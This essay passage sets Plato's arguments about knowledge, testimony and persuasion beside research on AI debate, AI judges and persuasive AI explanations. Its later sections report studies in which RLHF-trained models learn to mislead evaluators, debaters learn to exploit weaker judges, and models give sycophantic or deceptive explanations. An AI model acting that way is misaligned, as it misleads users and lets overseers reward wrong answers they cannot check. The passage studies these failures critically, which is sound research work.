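Theaetetus and Socrates reject every version of the definition they consider, and they end the dialogue without settling what knowledge is. The spelling lesson still improves on the image of the statues, because a stubborn man can hold a true opinion all his life without any reason for it, but he would do no better than the child when he met a new case.

### Belief that persuasion can dislodge

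Plato connects stability with teaching most directly in the *Timaeus*. There, the philosopher and astronomer Timaeus contrasts true opinion with *nous*, which Benjamin Jowett translates as "mind" and other scholars as "understanding". Teaching produces understanding, which always comes with a true account and which persuasion cannot overturn. True opinion comes from persuasion, has no true account, and can be overturned by persuasion. Timaeus adds that everyone has some true opinions, but only the gods and a very few human beings have understanding (51e).

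Timaeus is arguing that there are unchanging objects, the Forms, which people can grasp only with the mind, so he means a very high kind of understanding. If almost no one achieves it, an orator can hardly be blamed for failing to give it to 500 jurors. Socrates asks for less in the *Gorgias*, where ordinary pupils gain knowledge from arithmetic lessons.

The claim that nobody can be talked out of what he understands is also doubtful. A student may follow a proof completely and then lose confidence in it because a famous mathematician tells her it contains a mistake. She still remembers every step, and she may be right to worry, since mathematicians find errors that students miss. A Platonist could say that she never really understood the proof, but if only what survives persuasion counts as understanding, the claim is true by definition.

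It is easier to defend the weaker claim that the student, unlike someone who merely believes the theorem, can go back to the proof and look for the mistake. She can check what the mathematician says against the proof instead of relying on his reputation.

### Knowledge from other people

Most people would say they know where they were born, although they learned it from someone else. Philosophers use the term "testimony" for any case in which one person believes something because another has said it. If only eyewitnesses can know about the past, people know almost no history. Socrates would not know that Themistocles advised the Athenians, since he told Gorgias that he had only heard about it.

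Longworth defends the ordinary view by comparing testimony with memory. By the time a witness comes to court, he no longer sees the robbery, but his memory has preserved what he learned by seeing it. When he tells the jurors what happened, he can pass the same knowledge on to them. They can know about the robbery without having seen it themselves, although somebody had to see it.

A witness may have seen the event badly or forgotten it, and he may lie or claim more than he knows. The listener may misunderstand him or believe him too readily. Longworth thinks that if none of this happens, the listener can know what the witness knows. An orator fails to teach if he is not trying to pass on knowledge, or if he neither saw the event nor learned about it, directly or through others, from someone who did.

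This would solve Burnyeat's puzzle, at least in Fowler's translation, where the crime has no eyewitnesses and so nobody can tell the jurors about it from knowledge. But in the translation Nawar uses, Socrates says only that the jurors were not there. Lewis thinks the jurors do hear from witnesses. Translators often say that the jurors decide on "hearsay", but Athenian courts did not admit hearsay evidence, so Lewis takes Socrates to be contrasting a witness who saw the event with a juror who can only listen to him. If Lewis is right, Longworth's view works better as an account of testimony than of what Plato meant.

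Burnyeat noticed an independent problem for the eyewitness rule. It comes from Socrates' own principle that knowledge cannot be false:

1. A juror knows that the witness knows that Simon took the money.
2. Nobody can know something false.
3. So the juror can work out that Simon took the money, and can know it without having seen it.

To keep the eyewitness rule, someone would have to reject the first step and say that the juror cannot know what the witness knows unless he saw it too. As Longworth says, this is implausible. People often know that a friend knows her own address before they know the address themselves.

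The first step does require the juror to *know* that the witness knows. Usually a listener has only warranted trust, which means good reasons to think that the witness knows, such as evidence that he was there and has no reason to lie. This falls short of knowledge, because an honest witness with excellent eyesight can still mistake one man for another. Lewis describes something similar in modern courts, where jurors need not know that the defendant is guilty, but the rules for choosing juries and admitting evidence are meant to give them a well-justified belief. He finds little room for this in the Athenian system.

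Warranted trust is hard to place in Socrates' division of persuasion into two kinds. One patient believes a good doctor because the doctor's earlier patients recovered, and another believes an impostor because he has a fine voice. If the first patient has only warranted trust, Socrates classes both patients as believing without knowing. If the first patient gains knowledge from the doctor, he knows which treatment he needs without having learned any medicine. Either way, he is much better off than the second patient, and a city would want more people like him.

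A defender of Socrates can reply that it is easier to pass on facts through trust than to pass on understanding. Burnyeat himself made this reply in 1987, in a passage that Longworth quotes. A teacher can tell a pupil that certain steps prove a theorem, and the pupil can know, on the teacher's authority, that they do. But seeing how the steps fit together is "something one can only do for oneself". On this view, the pupil who looked out of the window during the arithmetic lesson may know after all that two odd numbers add up to an even one, but he still does not understand why. The philosopher Bernard Williams thought that a person who accepts a mathematical truth on authority does not know it at all, though Longworth notes that Williams gave little argument for this.

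A pupil can see a reason for himself with a teacher's help. The teacher's counters make the reason much easier to see, and the pupil might never have thought of pairing them on his own. Shaw (2011), in *Socrates and the True Political Craft*, holds that for Socrates a learner must take an active part to receive knowledge, which still leaves the teacher plenty to do. Understanding also depends on trust. A medical student may understand very well how a drug works, but she has accepted the measurements behind the explanation from people she has never met.

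### One patient in three states

Suppose a woman takes a daily tablet for high blood pressure, and after six months her readings are normal. She correctly believes that she should keep taking the tablet. A neighbour then tells her that normal readings mean she is cured, so she can stop.

She may have come to her belief in any of three ways, but which one makes no difference until the neighbour speaks, because she takes the tablet every morning regardless. Socrates meant this when he said that a man with a correct opinion is as good a guide to Larissa as a man who knows.

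First, suppose that she was merely persuaded. She started taking the tablets because a man with a warm voice gave a talk about his father's stroke. He was right about the tablets, but she would have believed him just as easily if he had been selling herbs. Now the neighbour tells her about an aunt who stopped her tablets and felt wonderful. The woman can choose between the two men only by how they affect her. She may go on taking the tablets out of habit, but if the neighbour is the better talker, she will probably stop.

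Now suppose that she trusts her doctor for good reasons. The doctor has examined her, has been right about her health before and gains nothing from the prescription. (How far a patient can judge such things is a separate problem.) She cannot see what is wrong with the neighbour's argument, which may sound sensible to her. But she can see that he is no better placed than she is to know about blood pressure, so she has a good reason to keep taking the tablets and ask the doctor.

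Her trust helps her less if the second speaker is another doctor with equally good qualifications, because most of her reasons for believing the first doctor also apply to the second. She can ask a third doctor, but she cannot herself judge the point the first two disagree on.

Finally, suppose that her doctor has taught her that the tablet lowers her blood pressure only while she is taking it. She can now see the neighbour's mistake: normal readings are what she would expect if the tablet is working, so they do not show that she can do without it. She can give the same answer to a doctor who uses the same argument, whatever his qualifications. She can also say what would change her mind, such as readings that stayed normal after her doctor had taken her off the tablet and kept checking. And when her husband wants to give up his cholesterol tablets because his last test was normal, she notices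 the same mistake. Nobody has told her anything about cholesterol, so she is applying what she learned to a new case, which the child in the spelling lesson could not do.

The woman is still not a doctor. She can defend one belief about her treatment without being able to explain how the tablet affects her blood vessels. Shaw attributes a similar middle position to Socrates. On Shaw's reading, Socrates has true beliefs that fit together, and he can defend them under questioning, but he lacks an expert's grasp of first principles.

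Her understanding could even get her into trouble. If she has also learned that salt raises blood pressure, she might conclude that a low-salt diet can replace the tablet and stop taking it without asking anyone, whereas the woman who only trusted her doctor would have asked first.

The explanation does not cover every objection. Suppose another doctor tells her that, according to new research, her tablets damage the kidneys. What she has learned about normal readings does not help her here, since it is true whether or not the tablets harm her kidneys. She has not read the research and could not assess it if she had, so she has to decide which doctor to believe.

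## Whether a non-expert can tell who knows

If two doctors disagree about a woman's tablets, she cannot study medicine before choosing between them. She needs some other way to tell which doctor knows, but Socrates argues in the *Charmides* that a non-expert has none.

### The false doctor in the *Charmides*

Most of Plato's *Charmides* (trans. W. R. M. Lamb, 1927) is an attempt to define *sōphrosynē*, a virtue that Lamb translates as "temperance". Critias, an Athenian aristocrat, proposes that it is a "science of science", which would let a person tell what he and others know and do not know. At the start of the dialogue, Critias provides a test case for this ability when he falsely tells young Charmides that Socrates is a doctor.

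Socrates grants for the sake of argument that such a science exists, and asks what it could do by itself (170a–171c):

1. People know health through medicine, harmony through music, and building through the builder's art.
2. So a man who has only the science of science can tell that someone knows something, but not what he knows.
3. Medicine differs from other sciences because it is about health and disease.
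4. To test a man who claims to be a doctor, one must therefore ask whether what he says and does about health and disease is right.
5. Nobody can do this without knowing medicine.
6. So only a doctor can tell a real doctor from a false one.

In the *Charmides*, Socrates sees how much people lose if they cannot tell who knows what. If they could, they would leave each task to someone who understood it, and households and cities would be run without error (171d–172a). His rule in the *Gorgias* that a city must choose the most skilful doctor seems to require citizens who can recognise one.

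The fifth step is the weak one, because a patient's family can see whether the patient recovers, even though they may have no idea whether the doctor was right to forbid food. Socrates uses this test himself when he tells Callicles that anyone who wants to be a public doctor should first ask whether he has ever cured anybody (514d–e). The *Charmides* argument is more convincing if the listener has only the doctor's words to judge by, as the crowd does in Gorgias's contest.

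### Goldman's five signs

In *Experts* (2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman starts from this passage and asks whether a novice can have good reasons for trusting one expert over another without first becoming an expert. John Hardwig, another philosopher, had called a layperson's reliance on experts blind because the layperson lacks the expert's reasons. Goldman agrees that the layperson lacks them, but thinks the layperson may have other reasons to believe that the expert's reasons are good, which would warrant trusting the expert. He considers five possible sources of such reasons. A trained speaker can fake some of these much more easily than others.

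The novice can listen to the experts' arguments. Many of their statements will be what Goldman calls esoteric, meaning that only someone in the field can tell whether they are true. But the novice may notice that one expert answers every objection while the other leaves some unanswered, and Goldman thinks this is some evidence that the first knows more. He trusts a quick, smooth manner less, since skilled debaters and coached witnesses have that too.

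Answering objections well is the sign of expertise that an orator can fake best, and Gorgias took questions on any subject. Goldman says he does not mean mere debating skill, but a novice who cannot assess the answers will have trouble telling a real answer from one that only sounds right.

The novice can also ask what other experts think. Goldman uses probabilities to show why counting them may mislead. Suppose a doctor would believe a certain claim about fevers 80% of the time if it were true and 20% of the time if it were false. Her belief is four times as likely if the claim is true, so a listener who started with even odds should move to 4 to 1. If a second, equally reliable doctor reaches the same view independently, the odds rise to 16 to 1. In general, when X and Y both believe a claim H, the odds on H are multiplied by

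[P(X believes H | H) ÷ P(X believes H | not H)] × [P(Y believes H | H and X believes H) ÷ P(Y believes H | not H and X believes H)]

where the upright bar means "given". If Y repeats whatever X says, the second bracket equals 1 and Y adds nothing. The same holds if Y copies X only 40% of the time, provided that he is no more likely to do so when X is right. A guru with a thousand such followers therefore gives the novice one opinion, not a thousand and one.

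An orator could easily exploit this by bringing ten friends to agree with him, much as Ariston said his opponents had done in court. Honest experts can also cause the problem if they all learned from one teacher or share a bias.

Credentials are a formal version of other experts' approval. Athens did not license doctors, and a man could simply claim to have studied with a famous one. A modern patient can check a medical degree with the university, which is much easier than evaluating a medical argument. But the degree is only as reliable as the people who award it, and the novice needs some reason to trust them. Goldman cites the psychologist Robyn Dawes, who argued that mental health professionals were well credentialed but had doubtful expertise.

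A speaker's interests are often easier to discover. Goldman cites a 1999 study of published research on new cancer drugs, which found unfavourable conclusions in 38% of the reports funded by non-profits and 5% of those funded by drug companies. Companies may have chosen better drugs to study, but a gap that large is a reason for caution. However, a speaker can hide who pays him, and one with no motive to lie may still know nothing about medicine. In Gorgias's contest, looking at the speakers' interests would not help, because both men want the job.

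Goldman thinks a speaker's track record may be a novice's best evidence of who knows. He replies to Socrates that a statement only experts can judge at one time may be easy for anyone to check later. Almost nobody can work out whether there will be a solar eclipse in Santa Fe on a given day in 2130, but anyone there on that day will be able to see whether it happens. If someone makes many such predictions and they come true, a novice can conclude that she knows something, without learning how she does it. Luck is an especially poor explanation when there were thousands of possible answers, as when a doctor picks the one medicine that works. People with good records can then train others and vouch for them, which gives credentials a basis.

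An orator cannot make an eclipse happen by persuading people that it will, so a track record is hard to fake in front of people who have watched it build up. But Gorgias imagines the orator and the doctor both arriving in a city. If they are strangers there, the citizens have only each man's word about his former patients. Goldman admits that a juror cannot leave the court to investigate either. A doctor's record is also harder to judge because many patients recover untreated. Goldman would have the novice check whether treated patients recover faster, but someone must keep count of the recoveries for the novice to do this.

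Goldman calls his conclusion "decidedly mixed". *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* is more pessimistic. It agrees with him that novices should not try to settle the experts' dispute themselves, since training gives experts too great an advantage. But it doubts that novices will reliably improve their beliefs by judging the speakers instead.

### Debate between AI systems

Some AI researchers have nevertheless built a method on winning an argument before a non-expert, the sign of knowledge that orators fake best. They expect AI systems to know more than the people who check their work, so those people will often be unable to tell whether a system's answer is right. In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed having two equally capable systems argue for opposing answers before a human judge. The debaters take turns or write simultaneously for a fixed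 number of rounds, and then the judge picks a winner. Developers could train the systems by rewarding the winner.

The proposal assumes that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie. Suppose one debater says that the captain in a story dies. The other can quote a later page where the captain is speaking. The judge can see that this is a serious problem for the first debater without reading the whole story. As Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) explain in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, the hope is that both debaters will tell the truth as convincingly as they can in every Nash equilibrium of the game, where neither could do better by changing only its own strategy.

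Early experiments with debate were not much more encouraging than the debates in *Nature of Man*, which the most glib speaker won. According to Kenton and colleagues, in 2022 debates of one or two turns between people did not significantly improve judges' answers to hard reading questions. The next year, Julian Michael and colleagues found that debates between skilled people helped judges, but debates between copies of the AI model GPT-4 did not.

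*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) reported the first strong result for AI debaters. Its questions were difficult ones about science-fiction stories, each with one right and one wrong answer. The debaters could read the story but the judge could not. In each of three rounds, each debater wrote up to 150 words and could quote the story, and a program marked the quotations that matched the text exactly. For comparison, some judges questioned a single AI adviser, which argued for the right answer half the time and the wrong answer otherwise, and other judges answered without help.

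| Help the judge received | Human judges correct | AI judges correct |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 48% |
| One adviser | 78% | 54% |
| Debate | 88% | 76% |

The human judges did almost as well as people who could read the stories, who had scored 89% on the same kind of question in earlier work. However, the judges were not typical, because the experimenters chose 21 of 30 recruits for how well they agreed with one another and explained their choices.

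Khan and colleagues also made the AI speakers more persuasive, for example by having a model write several arguments and picking the one most likely to persuade a judge. AI judges became less accurate when a single adviser was more persuasive, as Socrates would expect, but more accurate when both debaters in a pair were, because the debater with the right answer gained more from the extra skill. This is good evidence for Aristotle's view that truth has a natural advantage when both sides argue well, at least for questions about a story.

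### When there is no hidden story

A judge who has not read a story lacks only information, which the right quotation can often supply, but a judge who has never learned medicine lacks much more. Kenton and colleagues therefore tried nine kinds of task, including mathematics, logic and science questions, with 128 questions of each kind. AI models stood in for human judges in all the debates. The judges did better with debate than with a single adviser on every kind of task. When the debaters had a text that the judges could not see, the judges also did better with debate than alone, but not better than when they could read the text themselves. When nothing was hidden, debate gave little or no advantage over answering alone.

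Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that the single adviser was not hard to beat, because the experimenters made him argue for the wrong answer half the time. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that many human judges in Michael's experiments went wrong because a single adviser obscured the relevant evidence. In *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025) propose measuring how much a procedure favours truth-telling over deception, so that researchers can also compare debate with methods other than a single adviser.

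Kenton and colleagues also let the adviser choose which answer to defend, which is closer to how people use AI. The judge found the adviser equally convincing whether its choice was right or wrong. When an opponent argued against the adviser, the judge was much better at noticing a wrong choice but slightly worse at accepting a right one.

### Experiments with human judges

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, gave 192 people an AI system to consult on four questions each, about contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. The system's own answers were correct for three of each person's four questions, and the participants knew that it was right most of the time. Half of them first read arguments that an AI model had written for both answers. Everyone then questioned the system freely.

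After these conversations, people were right 71% of the time, but they would have been right 75% of the time if they had always accepted the system's answer. Seeing both arguments did not significantly improve accuracy overall, though it did make people more accurate when the system was wrong. People who read both arguments moved less towards the system's answer, and there was no clear evidence that they became better at telling its good answers from its bad ones, so they may just have become warier. Neither argument replied to the other, so this was not a full debate.

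Wariness can be useful to people who start out with a false belief. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), judges assessed claims about COVID-19. Debate beat a single adviser by 15.2% among judges with mainstream beliefs about the disease, but by only 4.7% among sceptics.

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) ran a larger experiment with 507 people. They wrote pairs of true and false statements about ten scientific and technical developments that most people know little about, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. About half of the participants began with a false general belief about the topic, for example that supersonic aircraft have never existed. Two copies of the AI model Claude Opus 4.5 then argued for the two statements, with three turns of up to 100 words each. Neither copy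 had a hidden text to quote from.

Judges who read a debate went from 41.3% correct to 57.6%, a statistically significant gain. Judges who questioned a single adviser went from 51.3% to 48.8%, yet became more confident. These results are the best evidence so far that debate can help ordinary people even when no text is hidden from them.

The gain is less impressive than it looks because the debate group started below 50%, the score expected from guessing. If the debate had only persuaded its judges to abandon their first beliefs and guess, they would have gained nearly nine of the sixteen points. The single-adviser group started at about 50%, so guessing would have gained it almost nothing. With roughly a hundred judges in each group, the final score of 57.6% is also hard to distinguish from guessing, and a city that chose its doctors this way would still often choose orators instead.

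When Carro and colleagues combined the answers of people who had read the same debate, accuracy rose from 43.1% to 62.5% with a simple majority vote, and to 65.3% with a vote weighted by confidence. Letting judges talk to one another after the debate did not improve accuracy further. Athenian jurors heard two speeches and then voted, probably without formal discussion, which is close to the procedure that worked best in this study.

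### AI models as judges

AI models are cheaper than people, so developers often use them to judge other models' answers. Results with human judges do not necessarily apply to AI judges. In experiments by Carro and colleagues, reading a debate raised the accuracy of one AI judge, GPT-5.2, from 84.9% to 90.4%, but lowered that of a small model, Gemma-3-4B, from 72.3% to 47.5%. Most other changes were too small to be sure of. Many of the judges probably knew the facts already, so a debate could help them little. According to Carro and colleagues, *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) found that debate helps AI judges only if the debaters are better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones.

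Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, tested how one side's explanation affects a judge when there is no opponent. All 14 judges were AI models that can take in images as well as text. Each judge saw an image, such as a chart or a medical scan, with a question and a proposed answer, and had to accept or reject the answer. The main set had 96 wrong answers and 84 right ones. The experimenters kept the image, question and answer the same and changed only the explanation.

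Without an explanation, the judges rejected 42.4% of the wrong answers on average. With an ordinary justification, written by another AI model, they rejected 29.7%, a drop of 12.7 points. Step-by-step reasoning produced a drop of 13.8 points. An ordinary justification also reduced the share of right answers they rejected, from 23.3% to 12.6%, so the judges had become more willing to accept any answer, right or wrong.

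Cai and colleagues separate this willingness from the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. They measure the ability as

*d′* = *z*(share of wrong answers rejected) − *z*(share of right answers rejected)

where *z* converts a share into a distance from the middle of a bell curve. A judge who rejects both kinds of answer equally often scores zero. The average rates give about 0.54 without an explanation and 0.61 with an ordinary one. Cai and colleagues calculated the score for each judge and found no clear average change. Overall accuracy fell by less than two points, so a developer who looked only at accuracy could easily miss how many more wrong answers the judges were accepting.

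The explanation had to support the particular answer, since judges rejected more when it was taken from a different question. Arguments that used 41 deliberate persuasion techniques had about the same average effect as ordinary justifications, so the training Gorgias offered would have helped a speaker little with these judges.

One result also bears on Socrates' claim that an orator cannot out-persuade an expert among people who know. On a set of easy questions, the judges answered 93% correctly alone, yet persuasive arguments reduced their rejection of wrong answers from 84% to 77%. Socrates could reply that they did not really know the answers, since knowledge is stable, but being able to answer correctly was evidently not enough to protect them from persuasion. On the main set, two of the 14 judges did not show this weakness and rejected more wrong answers when they saw explanations.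 With ordinary justifications, Gemini 3.1 Pro's rejection rate rose from 61.5% to 67.7% and GPT-5.6 Luna's from 28.1% to 38.5%, though Luna did show the weakness on a separate set of images.

### The Athenian contest with better rules

In the contest Gorgias describes, the doctor argues his own case but loses because the orator speaks better. In an AI debate between two copies of the same system, both sides know the subject and argue equally well, so neither wins merely by being more fluent. Aristotle wanted roughly this equality of skill when he told people with the truth on their side to learn rhetoric.

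The quotation check is an even clearer improvement. The magistrate in an Athenian court did not tell the jury whether a litigant had quoted the law correctly, whereas the program that Khan and colleagues used would have caught an invented law. It would not have caught a genuine sentence taken out of context, but the opponent could quote the next sentence. In Goldman's terms, the check turns a dispute that the judge could not assess into one that he can, because it is about what is written on the page. This would explain why the largest gains come from questions about a hidden text. A doctor who says that a patient with a certain fever should not eat can quote a medical book, but the judge then has to decide whether to trust the book.

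Experimenters also make sure that one of the two answers is right. Outside the laboratory, both sides may be wrong, like the speakers in *Nature of Man*, and then a judge who picks the better argument will still choose a falsehood. The debaters may also not really oppose each other. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025) lists real opposition among the assumptions of its experiments. Training can also teach debaters to win without being right. Carro and colleagues describe a 2026 study in which training debaters against a weaker AI judge raised accuracy in mathematics but also taught the debaters to exploit the judge's mistakes.

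Khan and colleagues could report that their human judges were right 88% of the time because other people had read the stories and knew the answers. That track record for the whole procedure gives someone who has not read a story good reason to trust the verdict of a similar debate about it. It gives much weaker reason to trust a debate about whether a new drug will damage the kidneys in twenty years. The patient has to decide whether to take the drug before anyone can check that answer.

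## When AI explanations convince non-experts

A patient who asks an AI system about a new drug usually hears one side of the question. No second system argues against the answer, and the first may support it with several paragraphs of reasons the patient cannot check. In most experiments, people given such reasons become more confident but remain poor at noticing when an answer is wrong.

### What an AI explanation explains

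An AI explanation may support an answer with facts about the world or with facts about the system itself. Suppose a bank's system predicts that a woman will not repay a loan. If the bank tells her that people with debts as large as hers often default, she has a reason to believe the prediction. If it tells her that the system gave most weight to her postcode, she learns how the system made the prediction. The statement about debts could be true even if the system never used her debts.

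Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025), in *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs*, note that research on "explainable AI" has traditionally tried to make a system's internal workings understandable. They think that large language models, the systems behind chatbots, blur the line between this and justifying a claim, because a model can write credible reasons that do not show how it reached its answer. To use this ability in their experiment, they gave GPT-3, an early model, a news headline and had it complete both "This is TRUE because" and "This is FALSE because". GPT-3 produced reasons for each, but neither text could show how it had judged the headline, because the experimenters had supplied the judgement.

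The same gap can arise when nobody means to deceive. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) had models answer multiple-choice questions and explain their choices in a separate step. The explanations might contain good physics, but the models wrote them after choosing the answers.

The comparison with orators mostly concerns the reasons given for claims about the world. An Athenian wanted to know whether food would harm a man with a fever, not how the orator had composed his speech. An accurate account of how the system reached its answer would still be useful to a patient, who could stop trusting the answer if it came from an advertisement. But if the system can make up that account too, reading it doesn't help the patient.

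### Accepting right and wrong answers

Suppose people see right and wrong answers from an AI system. Without explanations, they accept 70% of the right answers and 40% of the wrong ones. Explanations raise these rates to 85% and 55%.

Acceptance has risen by 15 points for both, so the gap between them is still 30 points. People are more convinced and no better at telling right from wrong. Whether this does them any harm depends on how often the system is right:

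| Right answers from the system | People judge correctly without explanations | People judge correctly with explanations |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 69% | 81% |
| 50% | 65% | 65% |
| 10% | 61% | 49% |

The explanations are equally convincing in every row. A company that tested them on a reliable system would find that people's judgements improved by 12 points, but only because people had become more willing to agree with a system that is usually right. On questions that the system mostly got wrong, the same willingness would make their judgements 12 points worse. Researchers therefore have to include plenty of wrong answers in an experiment and report separately how people respond to them.

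Some experiments ask people how confident they are instead of asking them to accept or reject. The experimenters can then take one right answer and one wrong answer at random and see how often people were more confident in the right one. This measure is called AUC. It is 0.5 for someone who guesses and 1 for someone who never makes a mistake. In the invented example it is 0.65 both with and without explanations, if ties count as half. (The *d′* score that Cai and colleagues used for AI judges would rise slightly, from 0.78 to 0.91, because it gives more weight to changes near 0% or 100%. Measures can disagree about small differences like this one.)

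### Advice from doctors, lawyers and AI systems

Gorgias imagined a crowd that preferred a fluent speaker to a real doctor. Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) tested something similar in *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*. They had GPT-3 answer 150 patient questions that doctors had also answered on the website HealthTap. Four physicians judged the AI answers, and the experimenters classed 56% as high accuracy and 44% as low. In one experiment, 96 people each rated ten answers without knowing who had written them.

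The participants called 95% of the high-accuracy AI answers valid, 87% of the low-accuracy ones and 81% of the doctors' answers. The difference between the last two figures was not statistically significant, so people accepted low-accuracy AI answers about as readily as doctors' answers, and they were about as willing to follow the advice in them. High-accuracy AI answers led low-accuracy ones by only eight points, although some of the low-accuracy answers were doubtful rather than wrong, because the experimenters put an answer in that group if most of the physicians said "maybe" or worse.

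The doctors did not always write well. One doctor's reply to an American football player who wanted to tape his fingers had several spelling mistakes and an unclosed bracket, while GPT-3's answer was tidy. Participants said they understood the AI answers better, and this may have affected how valid the answers seemed. But a patient can follow an instruction to take a tablet without understanding anything about the tablet.

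In a separate experiment, people tried to tell whether a doctor or an AI system had written each answer. They were right 50% to 53% of the time, no better than guessing, and were about as confident when they were wrong as when they were right.

The physicians' ratings complicate the comparison with Gorgias's crowd. Three physicians who knew which answers came from AI rated them less accurate than the doctors' answers. Other physicians, who rated the same answers without knowing the source, found no significant difference. The label may therefore have influenced people who know medicine, though the two groups contained different physicians. The blind ratings also mean that the public was not clearly wrong to like the AI answers, but it was wrong to like the poor ones nearly as much.

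People had some ability to tell lawyers' advice from ChatGPT's, but when they weren't told the source, they felt more confident acting on ChatGPT's. Schneiders, Hyde and colleagues (2024), in *Objection Overruled!*, wrote 18 requests for advice about UK traffic, planning and property law and collected an answer to each from a specialist lawyer and from ChatGPT. Participants rated how confident they would feel acting on the advice, from 1 to 9. When they did not know the source, they gave ChatGPT's advice an average of 7.23 and the lawyers' 6.74. A second group gave averages of 7.08 and 6.82. When the experimenters named the source, the difference almost disappeared.

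A third group tried to tell the lawyers' advice from ChatGPT's and did a little better than chance, with an AUC of 0.59. They could have done this by recognising a lawyer's style, without knowing whether the advice was legally sound. Schneiders and colleagues did not check whether any of the advice was correct, so the experiment cannot show that people preferred the worse adviser.

One example suggests how an AI explanation might convince a non-expert. A man writes that his father got a ticket under "Section 5(1)(a) of the Road Traffic Offenses law". ChatGPT repeats that title and explains what the section forbids. A lawyer answering the same question presumes that the ticket refers to section 5 of the Road Traffic Regulation Act 1984, which is about something else, and answers on that basis. He also points out that the man hasn't said clearly whether his father was driving a car. To a reader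 who knows no traffic law, ChatGPT may well sound more certain and the lawyer more confused, although the lawyer has noticed a problem with the question.

The lawyers worked under unusual conditions, since they rarely give advice in one paragraph and the experimenters did not pay them. Even so, their advice was longer on average than ChatGPT's, at 170 words against 124. ChatGPT's advice was harder to read by a standard formula, and Schneiders and colleagues wonder whether people took complexity for quality. That would be the opposite of the result for the medical answers, where people preferred the text they found easier. Neither experiment varied the style while keeping the content the same, so neither can show which features people responded to.

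### Explanations that raise confidence

Steyvers and colleagues did vary the explanation. Their 301 participants read questions with an AI model's answers and estimated the probability that each answer was correct. Some were multiple-choice questions on academic subjects that few participants had studied, and others were trivia questions. In the second experiment, the explanation could be long (a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model), short (24 to 34 words) or absent, leaving a sentence such as "I am sure that the answer is [A]".

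People were more confident in an answer when it came with a short explanation than with none, and still more confident when the explanation was long. They did not become better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Their average AUC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none, a difference too small to matter. This is close to the invented example, except that people here could hardly tell right answers from wrong ones even without explanations.

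The models had better information than their explanations conveyed. A language model assigns a probability to each possible answer, which the experimenters could see but the participants could not. These probabilities distinguished right answers from wrong ones with an AUC of 0.75 to 0.78, compared with 0.59 or 0.60 for people who read the models' ordinary explanations.

Steyvers and colleagues also tried to pass this information on. They had the models begin their explanations with "I am sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am not sure", and looked only at the cases where the wording matched the model's probability. In those cases people were considerably better at judging the answers, but no better at choosing an answer themselves. Similarly, a doctor who admits to being unsure gives a patient who relies on warranted trust a useful reason to be careful, but does not tell the patient which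 treatment is right.

Danry and colleagues studied what happens when an AI's explanation supports a falsehood. Their 589 participants each rated 20 news headlines on a scale from 1 ("Definitely False") to 5 ("Definitely True"). After each rating, an AI system told them whether the headline was true, and they could revise their rating. About half of the participants saw only the verdict, and the rest also saw a reason for it. About half of the verdicts were wrong.

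A wrong verdict without an explanation raised belief in false headlines by an estimated 0.71 points and lowered belief in true ones by 1.72. Adding a deceptive explanation raised belief in false headlines by another 0.32 points and lowered belief in true ones by another 0.72. The verdict alone caused most of the damage, but the explanation added considerably to it.

The deceptive explanations also changed people's ratings more than the honest ones did. Danry and colleagues suggest that the false explanations may have been more novel or more emotional. A simpler possibility is that when someone already believes a true headline, an honest explanation can raise their rating only a little, while a deceptive one can lower it a lot. The experimenters had not preregistered this comparison, and by itself it does not show that lies are better at persuading people who have no opinion yet.

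People did notice some bad reasoning. One headline claimed that Planned Parenthood, an American organisation that provides abortions, had announced an event called "Abort-a-Palooza". The deceptive explanation said the headline was true because the organisation was planning a bus tour, which would not make the headline true even if the tour were real. Explanations like this, whose reasons did not support the verdict, led to less belief in false headlines than explanations whose reasons did. A non-expert can therefore sometimes test an expert by checking whether the conclusion follows from the premises, without knowing whether the premises are true, but this test won't expose a liar who reasons well from invented facts.

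Participants who scored higher on a test of whether people stop to reflect before answering were no better protected against deceptive explanations. Those who called themselves knowledgeable about a false headline believed it slightly more after reading a deceptive explanation. Socrates would expect people who think they know to be easy to mislead, but these participants rated their own knowledge, and the experimenters did not test it.

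### Training for approval

Developers often train language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rate a model's outputs, and training rewards the kind they approve of. If raters cannot tell a right answer from a persuasive wrong one, training will reward both, and the model may become more persuasive without becoming more accurate.

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) reports an early experimental test of this worry. It concludes that the training reward led models to exploit human weaknesses and persuade evaluators even when the models were wrong. One experiment instead used a perfect reward, which a question-answering model received only for correct answers and a programming model only for programs that passed every test. Both models became more accurate, but human approval rose only slightly or even fell. The training did nothing to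 improve the explanations of the answers, so evaluators often found them unconvincing and said they were unsure.

In this second result, the model is in the same position as the doctor in Gorgias's contest. It was trained only to give correct answers, and it did not learn to convince people that they were correct. A developer who wants people to use those answers has a good reason to train the explanations too, much as Aristotle thought truthful speakers should learn rhetoric. But rewarding explanations for convincing people brings back the original problem of persuasion without knowledge.

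Later, debaters who trained against an AI judge learned to exploit its mistakes too. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (Jones and Bergen, 2024) warns that developers could also reward a model directly for changing people's minds, and that the model might then find methods of persuasion that its developers do not understand.

Danry and colleagues mention another effect of training on human feedback, called sycophancy, in which the model gives people answers that match what they already believe. This is closer to what Socrates meant by flattery than anything else in these experiments, because the answer succeeds by pleasing the listener. A long explanation of a law, by contrast, may convince people without pleasing them.

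### AI against expert persuaders

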